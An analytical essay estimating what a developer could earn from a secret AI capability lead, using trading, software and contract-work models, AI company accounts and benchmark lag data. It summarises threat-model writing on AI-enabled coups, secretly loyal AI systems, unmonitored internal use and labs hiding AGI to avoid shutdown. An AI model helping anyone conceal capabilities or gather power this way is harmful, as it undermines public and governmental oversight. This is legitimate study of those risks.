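# How much money a secret AI lead could earn before rivals catch up

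## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use a new model in their own work before they sell it. Their engineers write code with it and run experiments on it, and the public gets a version some months later, often with more restrictions. A developer's use of a model in its own work is called *internal deployment*, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. While it lasts, outsiders have only a rough idea of what the developer has.

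A *secret lead* is an extreme case of that ordinary gap, in which one developer has a capability that no rival can match and outsiders do not know of it. How much money could the developer make with that capability before a rival caught up, and what would the money buy? Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, claimed in March 2026 that the first laboratory to build a superhuman AI would probably stay quiet and trade on the financial markets, according to gentic.news' *The First AGI Would Be a Secret Weapon for Financial Markets* (2026).

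The *lead window* runs from the day the capability first works until a rival matches it, whether or not anyone has discovered the secret by then. The worked examples use three lengths, chosen with the measured gaps between leading developers in mind: a *short window* of seven weeks, a *middle window* of four months and a *long window* of twelve months. The holder may not notice that the window has closed, especially if it watches only its competitors' public products, because rivals use their models internally before they release them.

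A successful secret lead would leave hardly any public record, so estimates have to rely on related cases, such as how much trading firms earn or how fast openly sold AI products gain customers. Each worked figure is an illustration that depends on its stated assumptions.

### Who could hold one

The simplest holder of a secret lead is a whole company. Hundreds of employees might use the model every day while customers and competitors know nothing about it. The company can use all its chips and money to exploit the lead, and keep what it earns. The drawback is that many people have to keep the secret.

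A company's leaders could also keep the lead secret from most of their staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people might use AI to seize power, expects fewer people to have access to the strongest systems as those systems become more dangerous. It argues that a chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. Senior people also help decide how a company divides its *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, and could direct more of it to their own projects.

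A small group inside the company could not yet build a secret lead of its own, because many researchers currently need to handle a model to improve it. Forethought argues that once AI systems can do that research themselves, a handful of people could develop stronger models without involving colleagues, perhaps without anyone else realising how capable those models were. When the study came out in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do.

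Such a group would own neither the chips nor the company's cash. Using them for its own profit without authority would be theft, which is outside the question. The group matters for these estimates only if it has that authority, and even then it can earn money only with the share of the compute it controls.

### Three ways to turn a capability into money

A *route* is a way of turning the capability into money, and the estimates cover trading, software sales and contract work.

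In trading, the holder buys and sells shares, bonds, currencies or other assets using better forecasts than other investors have. The *edge* is the expected gain on a trade before costs, as a share of the sum traded. Large orders worsen the price the trader gets, because a big buyer pushes the price up while it is still buying. Traders call this *price impact*, and it limits what any edge can earn. Suppose the edge is 0.1%, and price impact costs 0.01% of the whole sum for every $1 billion traded in a day. Trading $1 billion then earns $0.9 million. Trading $5 billion earns $2.5 million, since price impact takes half the edge, and trading $10 billion earns nothing. A route's *capacity* is the most it can earn in a given time before its own size starts to reduce the profit, which in this example is $2.5 million a day.

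An edge also shrinks when others share it. Researchers at Stanford's business school built an AI analyst that made its gains using public information, mostly simple variables such as a firm's size and the value of its shares traded. One of them, Noh, told Stanford GSB that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool. Language models have a poor public trading record so far. The newsletter writer magis, in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, found no persistent edge in the trading bots that people have publicised. As the title suggests, a trader with a working method would have good reason to keep it secret, so these failures are little evidence of what such a trader could do.

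Software sales work differently because they are limited by how quickly customers buy. The holder of the secret model would sell programs the model has written, since customers given access to the model itself would soon measure what it can do. Extra copies of a program cost almost nothing to make, but buyers have to hear of the product, try it, approve the purchase and pay. This takes time even for a famous seller. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a year to grow from more than 950 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September 2025 to more than 11,900, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

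In contract work, a client pays for a finished job, such as custom code, a translation or an engineering analysis, and the holder's system does most of the work. Payment can come sooner than for a new product because the client already wants the job done. But each job uses fresh compute, whereas a software firm can sell the same program repeatedly. The holder could not use the system for a contract that requires named people to do the work, since passing off its output as theirs would be fraud.

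### Why only cash counts

News about AI companies mixes several kinds of figures, all in billions of dollars. *Revenue* is what a business has charged its customers over a stated period. *Run rate* is current monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a year. *Profit* is revenue minus costs. A *valuation* is what investors think the whole company is worth. *Cash in hand* is money the company can spend today.

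A hypothetical firm with a secret lead and a four-month window shows how much these can differ. It spends two months building a software product, then sells $100 million of it in the third month and $300 million in the fourth before a rival catches up. Its compute and other costs total $160 million, which it must pay immediately, while its customers pay a month after they buy. Suppose investors would value such a firm at ten times its run rate.

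| Measure | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | ten times the run rate | $36 billion |
| Run rate | $300 million × 12 | $3.6 billion |
| Revenue | $100 million + $300 million | $400 million |
| Profit | $400 million − $160 million | $240 million |
| Change in cash | $100 million received − $160 million paid | −$60 million |

The firm ends its window with $60 million less than it started with. Banks commonly lend against unpaid invoices, so a loan against the firm's $300 million of them might bring its spendable sum to somewhere between that loss and the $240 million profit. The firm can't get the $36 billion, because it would first have to persuade investors that the lead was real, and it could hardly do that without telling them about it.

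Anthropic's accounts show the same gaps at full scale. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Fortune (2026) gave its run rate in May as $47 billion. Half a year at that pace would bring in $23.5 billion, but revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Sales had been much lower in the winter. The run rate then proved too low as a forecast. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which leaves nearly $17 billion for the third quarter. Run rate also has no standard definition. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a vendor's site, notes that some companies scale up recent revenue and others recent bookings. Any figure that assumes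 twelve months of sales is a bad guide to what a four-month lead would earn.

Profit depends on which costs one counts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists an operating loss of $0.7 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, involved no payment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and their value in its accounts rose with its valuation.

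Valuations change even more freely. In October some investors cut their figure for Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). In November the first day of public trading raised it from about $1.5 trillion back to about $2 trillion. Anthropic received no money from either change, but it did from the sale of new shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's part of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion, roughly 5% of the valuation at the offer price.

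A developer's cash can also come from outside its business. Anthropic held about $131 billion when it filed to go public, but it had raised $141 billion from investors, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its cash flow for the half-year was only $3.9 billion. A developer this rich would start its window with a great deal to spend even without a lead. *Net yield*, the measure for every route, excludes that starting money. It is the money the lead has added by the end of the window, after computing and other costs.

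### How the sums work

One formula covers each of the routes:

Net yield = earning rate × (window − start-up delay) − compute cost

Earning rate = the smaller of what the market absorbs and what the compute can produce, per month

The start-up delay is the time before money begins to arrive. It covers building a product, opening accounts, finding clients and waiting for the first payments. If the delay is longer than the window, the route earns nothing. Costs other than compute, such as brokers' fees or refunds, are subtracted from the earning rate. The formula ignores tax, so its results are somewhat too high.

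Suppose a route earns $1 billion a month after a two-month start-up. Before compute costs, it earns nothing in the short window, $2 billion in the middle one and $10 billion in the long one. The long window is three times the length of the middle one, but the route earns five times as much in it because the start-up takes up a smaller share of the time. Now suppose compute costs $300 million a month from the first day.

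| Window | Months of earning | Before compute cost | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (seven weeks) | 0 | $0 | −$0.5 billion |
| Middle (four months) | 2 | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Long (twelve months) | 10 | $10 billion | $6.4 billion |

The compute figure matters a good deal, because at $550 million a month the middle window would end in a loss of $0.2 billion. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to Financial Express.

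The second line of the formula sets two limits on the earning rate, and the lower one applies. If clients would buy $1 billion of contract work a month but the holder's chips can produce only $250 million of it, the holder takes in $500 million before costs in the middle window. More chips would raise that figure, but they wouldn't help a trader who has already reached the capacity of the market.

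The three routes also use the same chips. A developer that gives all its compute to contract work has none left for trading, so an estimate that adds up earnings from all three has to divide the compute among them first. Using compute to earn money also leaves less for research that might lengthen the lead.

A constant earning rate is a simplification, because sales usually climb. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, which Kahawatungu takes from the S-1, was more than twice its first-quarter revenue. A constant rate set at the level a business reaches late in the window will therefore overstate the total, most of all in the short and middle windows.

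### What the question leaves out, and what counts as power

The estimates cover only legal business, so they exclude theft, fraud and hacking into other people's accounts or systems. The takings from crime depend on the victims' defences and on the police, and market capacity is a poor guide to either. A holder willing to break the law might therefore get more than these sums, at least for a while. The estimates also assume that outsiders do not know about the lead. How a holder might keep it secret is a separate question.

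We can learn little about power from a yield in dollars until we compare it with the price of what the money could buy. According to Forethought, a leading AI project could buy more chips to extend its advantage, or lobby for restrictions on its competitors. In one of the study's scenarios, a company takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots. These examples suggest comparing a yield with the prices of compute, political influence and physical assets. Purchases of all three leave some public trace in contracts, spending records or company accounts. Unlike the other two, compute can feed back into the lead, since more chips can mean better models and more earnings.

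Prices don't measure some kinds of power. Much of Forethought's study concerns AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, or the hacking of automated weapons. Neither depends much on how much money the holder has, so those dangers would remain even if a secret lead earned very little. Prices also leave out delivery time. A data centre that takes two years to build would be no use in a twelve-month window, even if the holder could afford it.

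## Three views of what a secret lead is worth

Writers disagree about where the value of a secret AI lead would come from. Some think the holder would earn most by using the system itself, above all in the financial markets. Others think selling it openly would earn more, because customers and investors pay for what they can see. Still others think money matters little, since the holder could use the system to build a better one or to gain influence directly. Most of these arguments appeared in blog posts, forum threads and interviews, and few include calculations.

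### Secret use pays better than selling access

In a social media post of about fifty words, Mollick wrote that the markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". If such a system is possible, he wrote, the first laboratory to develop one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", which "beats charging for API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software use a model for a fee. The quotations come from gentic.news, which labels the article around them as AI-generated, but Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* reports the same two claims.

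The claim is true "by definition" only if the system is superhuman at forecasting prices. A market price reflects information from thousands of traders and their computers. A system that forecast better than all of them would find mispriced assets, and its owner could profit without winning customers or building a product. But a model could write software better than any engineer and still forecast next month's interest rates no better than the market does. Mollick also gave no estimate of how much a trader could earn before their own trades moved prices enough to eliminate the advantage.

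Abramovitch (2026), a former quantitative trader, argues the point at more length in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026. His starting point is that AI companies spend more than they take in, and investors will not cover the difference for ever. The companies could raise prices, and he thinks some customers would pay ten or a hundred times what they pay now. But a company cannot easily tell which ones, and customers can switch to a competitor with little trouble. Competitors can also *distil* a public model, which means training another model on its outputs, and he expects open-source developers to catch up that way in six to twelve months.

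His main claim is that in trading, the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, and those firms then have to divide the smaller total. He gives an example in the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. Bitcoin trades at prices 1% apart on two exchanges, and $100 million a year changes hands at that gap, so the only trader who knows about it makes $1 million a year. A second trader narrows the gap to perhaps 0.5%. The two then make $500,000 a year between them, or $250,000 each if they split the volume evenly. The first trader has lost $750,000 a year and the second has gained a third of that, so the second could never pay enough to make selling the secret worthwhile.

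Abramovitch's rule of thumb, that total profit falls in inverse proportion to the number of traders, may be too steep. The trader with a 0.1% edge earns at most $2.5 million a day because of its own price impact. If two traders have the same edge, and each picks the sum that earns it most given what the other is trading, each trades about $3.3 billion and earns $1.1 million a day. The total falls by a ninth, where Abramovitch's rule would halve it. With ten such traders, it falls by two-thirds, to about $0.8 million. Even under this gentler assumption, the first trader still couldn't sell the secret at a price that suits both sides, because it would lose $1.4 million a day when the second trader arrives, which is more than the newcomer would earn.

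A developer that does the work itself also keeps the part of the gain that a customer would have kept. But none of this applies to products whose value to one buyer doesn't depend on who else has them, such as a bank's accounting program, which is just as useful if a supermarket runs the same one. Abramovitch accepts this and claims only that margins in a few industries are so high that a company would rather keep its best model to itself there. He expects the company to go on selling a second-best model to the public.

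One reader asked why, in that case, shopping centre owners lease units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that an owner's advantage lies in the building. Selling coffee has low margins and others do it at least as well, so the owner does better by charging rent. He thought financial trading was different because the profits are large and an AI developer can hire the skills it lacks. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic probably employ more former quantitative traders than any trading firm does. Another reader thought AI companies would fail at running businesses outside computing, because their heads lack the knowledge needed to run a drug company, for example. That reader expected them to enter the software business first.

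Abramovitch guessed that in under a year the developers could set up trading firms that made $1 billion or more after all expenses. He did not publish how he reached that figure. Even if he is right, a business that needs most of a year to get going would earn nothing during a lead of seven weeks or four months.

Abramovitch also sees signs that the change has begun. He writes that companies keep models internal for longer than safety testing requires, that some already work with trading firms, and that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs. Each of these has other possible explanations. For example, he also says that companies use their unreleased models to develop the next ones, and this research brings in no money by itself. He repeats a rumour that one AI laboratory already uses its own models to trade. When a reader asked for the source, he linked to a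 post on X and added that he had heard the claim many times. The rumour is unverified, so no estimate should rest on it.

### Selling openly brings in more

In June 2026, US government restrictions affected two new models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the limits on Fable 5 (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). Dean Ball, who worked on the US AI Action Plan, published a list of objections to the policy. The two that Willison (2026) quotes amount to an economic case for releasing models early and widely.

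Ball's first objection concerns training costs. A frontier model costs an enormous sum to train, and its developer recoups much of that in the few months after release, while the model is broadly available and still among the best. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay is "eating into the narrow window that labs have to make their ...". Ball has a stake in the matter, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records his announcement that he was joining the company to build a policy team, but his point doesn't depend on who makes it. He and Abramovitch agree about how quickly rivals catch up, but Ball wants developers to sell as fast as possible while they are ahead, whereas Abramovitch thinks the selling period is too short to be worth relying on.

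Ball had in mind a delay imposed by a government. A developer that chooses to hold a model back loses the same sales, but it presumably has a better use for the model. The cost of the delay depends on whether rivals can start catching up before the model is released. Suppose the new model would earn $1 billion a month more than the developer's older ones, after compute costs, until a rival matches it. If a rival will match it four months after it first works, whatever the developer does, then two months of secrecy cost $2 billion in lost sales, and secret use has to earn more than $1 billion a month to be worth it. If rivals can catch up only by distilling the released model, and need four months to do so, the developer still earns the full $4 billion, two months late, plus whatever it earned in secret. In practice, rivals do their own research and also learn from public models, so the true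 cost is somewhere between these two cases.

Ball also objects that developers and their backers are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. Nobody, he writes, builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might allow to use a model. The same reasoning applies to a developer that serves only itself, unless its trading or contract work can use that many chips. This argument is stronger against years of secrecy than against months, because a developer that keeps a model secret for four months can use the chips it already has.

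Visibility also matters for ordinary sales, because customers pay extra for a better model once they have tried it. A developer that keeps its model secret and sells software written by it can't advertise what makes the software good, so it has to compete on price and on whatever buyers can check for themselves. It also gets no data from customers using the model. Abramovitch notes that Cursor, a company whose coding tool runs other developers' models, records which changes its users prefer and trains its own models on the results.

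According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post about how funding might affect the pace of AI progress, investors tolerate heavy losses for now but won't do so indefinitely. A recession or a fall in share prices would make them demand profits, and companies would then move staff and money from long-range research to products that sell. Abramovitch also assumes investors are impatient, but he expects their pressure to push companies into running businesses of their own. Which of the two companies chose would depend on which made a profit sooner.

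One of Abramovitch's readers doubted that selling access loses money in the long run. This reader argued that developers run at a loss because they buy research compute for next year's needs, while they sell use of their current models at a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) of 50% to 70%. On this view, a developer could move chips from research to customers and turn a profit within weeks or months, if there was enough demand. Another reader responded to Abramovitch's worry about funding by arguing that the companies could keep raising money on this scale by going public, because many investors want a stake in AI.

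Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is a well-known counterexample to the case for openness. It raised $2 billion without any public product, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. The Information reported that his co-founder Daniel Gross had said raising capital would not be one of the company's problems. So some investors will fund a company on its founder's reputation. But $2 billion is a small fraction of what Ball's data centres cost, and those investors already knew who Sutskever was. It would be harder to raise fifty times as much on a claim that nobody could examine.

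A developer can also keep selling its older model while using the new one itself, as Abramovitch expects. The loss from secrecy is then only the difference between what the two models would have earned. That difference could be small if most customers are content with the older model, but large if a competitor releases something better and they leave. Announcing a very capable model is also risky because the government may not let the developer sell it freely, as the June restrictions showed.

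### Money is not the main path to power

Forethought's study treats money as a small part of how a lead turns into power. It focuses on *exclusive access*, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. Superhuman planning or persuasion would help anyone who wanted power, but if everyone had it, people could use it to keep one another in check, so the danger comes from unequal access. Someone with exclusive access might gain influence directly, without needing to earn money first.

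According to Forethought, the gaps will probably widen even if nobody plans it. Rising training costs leave fewer organisations able to compete. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test. Governments might merge several projects into one for security. Developers will probably keep the most dangerous skills from the public altogether. Other skills usually reach the public after a delay of some months, and the faster progress is, the further the public version falls behind in that time.

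Some people expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and capabilities grow extremely quickly. If they are right, the holder of a secret lead would do best to put its chips into research, because each gain would make the next one easier.

A small calculation shows why this might matter more than earnings. Suppose a developer's nearest rival needs four months to reach the developer's current position, and the new system lets the developer work one and a half times as fast as the rival. When the rival gets there, the developer has done work that would take the rival another six months, so its lead has grown to six months. After those six months, the lead is nine. Now suppose the developer gives half its chips to customers and traders, and this halves its advantage in speed. After the first four months it is five months ahead instead of six. Whether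 its earnings make up for the lost month depends on what a month of lead is worth.

The estimate depends on a speed-up that nobody can know in advance, and it assumes that the rival gets no faster. If the rival's own models speed up its work just as much, it finishes the original four months of work in under three, and the lead shrinks in calendar time. Improvements may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Some sceptics expect progress to accelerate smoothly and competitors to stay close, so they doubt that any developer will pull far ahead. They add that cheap models do much of what expensive ones do, which would make a modest lead worth little.

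Daniel Kokotajlo expects secrecy even if nobody wants to trade. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that three to nine months already pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement. He predicts that the leaders would try to lengthen that delay if they had artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would meanwhile use it to automate their own research. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job.

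He gives them defensive motives. They would fear a public backlash, general chaos, and competitors racing harder on hearing the news. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut the project down or slow it. The Manhattan Project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. A leader with any of these motives would keep a lead secret even if selling openly paid better, so secrecy doesn't show that a company has found a profitable use for its model.

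The fear of intervention has since become more plausible. The US government restricted new models in June 2026, and Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reprints a passage in which Ball argued that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos "implicates the sovereignty of the state itself". Kokotajlo expects the leaders to tell the White House anyway, because a president who already knows about the project is less likely to close it when someone speaks out. The public and most rivals would still not know about it.

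Kokotajlo thinks all this would be a disaster, because only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide what to do about their findings. He wants companies to commit to reporting what their internal systems can do. He once believed openness would make the race worse, but he now thinks rivals are working about as fast as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public knew. If he is right, secrecy does little to slow competitors, and one of the leaders' reasons for it is mistaken.

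A developer might also be unable to keep research on this scale secret. Employees might talk, and large data centres are visible from the air and use a lot of electricity. Powerful models may need to learn from millions of customers, and investors are easier to persuade in public. People who think secrecy is feasible answer that research by AI systems would involve far fewer employees, and that a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. Kokotajlo concedes that learning from customers would be hard to conceal, and says he would be glad if AGI needed it. To raise money, a developer could sell weaker models or work with an industry where good analysis is very valuable, such as quantitative finance. Even a developer that cared only about research might therefore trade to pay for its chips.

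Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study, is more guarded about what exclusive access would achieve. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, he says that an AI company has such access by default, whereas a head of government would have to intervene in the company's work to get it. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether a head of government could seize control of a country with exclusive access alone, Davidson said that was "a lot less clear". He said the most obvious use would be to get advice on gaining influence over institutions, and that someone could skip that step only if the more speculative claims about superintelligence were true. A company also starts with less legal authority than a government. He knew of some cases of companies backing coups, mostly rich American firms in poor countries, but considered them rare.

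Davidson also thinks the relevant skills may arrive at different times. He was surprised by studies in which AI systems were about as persuasive as the best humans. Strategic planning in politics seems harder to him because developers can't check a political plan automatically, as they can code or a proof, so he expects that skill to come later than coding and mathematics. An early secret lead might therefore be strong in software and AI research but weak in politics. It would also be weak in trading if forecasting markets is more like politics than mathematics.

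### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that evidence could settle, at least roughly.

- How long does a lead last, and does releasing the model shorten it? A lead of a few weeks would leave little time to build a trading firm or to gain from faster research. If rivals catch up mainly by copying what they can see, keeping the model secret costs few sales.
- How quickly does an edge shrink as its owner trades more? Mollick's argument needs markets large enough to absorb big trades before price impact takes the profit. If they are not, the holder will soon have money and chips to spare for something else.
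- What would the system be best at? A lead in coding suits software sales and AI research. Trading and political influence call for skill at predicting people and events, which may develop later or not at all.
- How much more will customers pay for the best model than for the second best? Abramovitch guesses about 20% for an ordinary new version. Ball's emphasis on the first few months implies that the newest models earn much more than older ones, and the accounts of AI companies offer some evidence on this.
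- Will investors fund something they can't inspect? Safe Superintelligence found some who would pay for its founders' reputation, but at a scale far below that of the largest data centres.
- How much faster would the system make the developer's own research? If the answer is only slightly, its chips are worth more in trading or contract work. With a large speed-up, selling their output would be a mistake.
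- Could the developer keep the secret, and what would a government do on learning of it? Early discovery would end the secrecy and perhaps the use of the model, so the holder would have less time for any plan.
- What could the holder buy before the window closed? Even large earnings would add little to its power if chips, political influence and factories took longer to obtain than the lead lasted.

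## How long a lead lasts before rivals catch up

Nobody outside the AI companies can directly measure how long a secret lead lasts. The best substitute is a ranking of released models, which shows when one developer's best public model overtakes another's. The ranking needs correcting because developers have usually had a model for some months before they release it.

### Time at the top of a public ranking

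The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The best models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each test, which gives the expected score for a model at any point on the scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

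OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times from then until the start of July 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

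But a company often overtakes itself. By the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, only nine of those 17 changes passed the lead to a different company. Counting by company gives much longer spells:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 10 weeks |
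| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 29 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 26 weeks |

The median spell in the lead after GPT-4's is 11 weeks, and OpenAI has had three spells of six months or more. But a spell can last longer than rivals take to match any one model, because a company could lead for six months by releasing four models in succession, even if rivals matched each one within weeks.

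The dates are also less exact than they look. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but each score has a margin of error of several points. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of OpenAI's o3, so a rival had practically matched o3 after 12 weeks, although OpenAI kept the top place until November.

Which company leads also depends on the skill measured. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A developer that wanted to sell software in secret would care about the software engineering comparison, while a trading firm might care about neither.

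### How far behind the others are

The table shows how far each developer trails, based on when the leading model first scored as high as that developer's best model. It uses Epoch's scores up to early August 2026. Anthropic's entry is the last model it released before taking the lead.

| Developer | Model and release date | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | 10 weeks |
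| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 157.7 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 12 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 19 weeks |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 21 weeks |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 8 July | 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | 30 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | 154.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | 30 weeks |

A company's lag behind the leader grows between releases and drops suddenly when it releases a better model. By the end of July, Google had released nothing better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and was more than seven months behind. Anthropic was 12 weeks behind with Opus 4.8, but it took the lead 12 days later when it released Claude Fable 5.

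A lead lasts until the nearest rival catches up. Slower developers still matter after that, because each one takes a share of the same trades or offers the same software. In the last stage, an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, matches the capability, making it available to anyone with enough chips.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. Four months may be an underestimate, because OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier comparison, from October 2025, put the lag at about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

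Government testers have found similar or somewhat longer lags. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. But on AISI's cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a much longer attack on its own, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

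In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since AISI's test, because the two organisations used different tasks. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed American developers by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

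### Why a ranking can't time a secret lead

A spell at the top of a ranking starts when a developer releases a model and ends when a rival releases a better one. The lead window depends instead on when each company's model first works. Call the time between a model first working and its release its internal period. Then:

Lead window = time on the ranking + leader's internal period − rival's internal period

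If both companies hold their models back for the same time, the lead lasts as long as the leader's time at the top of the public ranking. A calculation that adds the leader's internal months to its public lead should also subtract the rival's, because the rival has unreleased models too.

Estimates of how long developers keep models private before release are mostly guesswork, including the three to nine months that Kokotajlo gives in his post for the AI Futures Project. Suppose a model leads the public ranking for seven weeks. If its developer kept it private for nine months and the rival kept its own private for three, the real lead was nearly eight months. If the developer kept it private for three months and the rival for nine, the rival had the capability more than four months earlier, so the ranking might not show which company was first.

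Something like this happened with o3. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for the last 16 days of that period. If the December version of o3 was about as strong as the released one, Google never had a lead over OpenAI.

The formula also assumes that keeping a model secret has no effect on rivals. A rival can't distil a model it can't use, and it may not know the capability is possible. Some of the measured lags would therefore have been longer if the leader had released nothing. This applies most to open-weight developers, who in Abramovitch's view catch up mainly by distillation, and less to a company such as Google that does its own research on a similar scale.

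### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a developer having a model that the public did not. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated an early version in March 2026, so the model was working by then. On 7 April Anthropic announced it and said it was too powerful to release. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities in common applications, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Anthropic must have been using it for some time to find so many.

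About 50 partners received access, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, as Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

At the announcement, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Axios had reported that OpenAI and others were already working on such models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a large unreleased model, known internally as Spud, in Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. The same article raised the possibility that talk of danger was partly marketing, or a cover for having too little compute to serve the public. If either were true, a restricted release would be weak evidence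 of a long lead.

The index suggests that OpenAI had caught up 16 days after the announcement. GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest version, scored 161.7, against 162.5 for Fable 5. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at the usual rate and is much smaller than the margin of error. But Epoch AI's list of released models doesn't include Mythos Preview itself, and a public version may be weaker than the one inside the company. Mythos Preview also stood out for finding vulnerabilities, while the index averages over many other skills.

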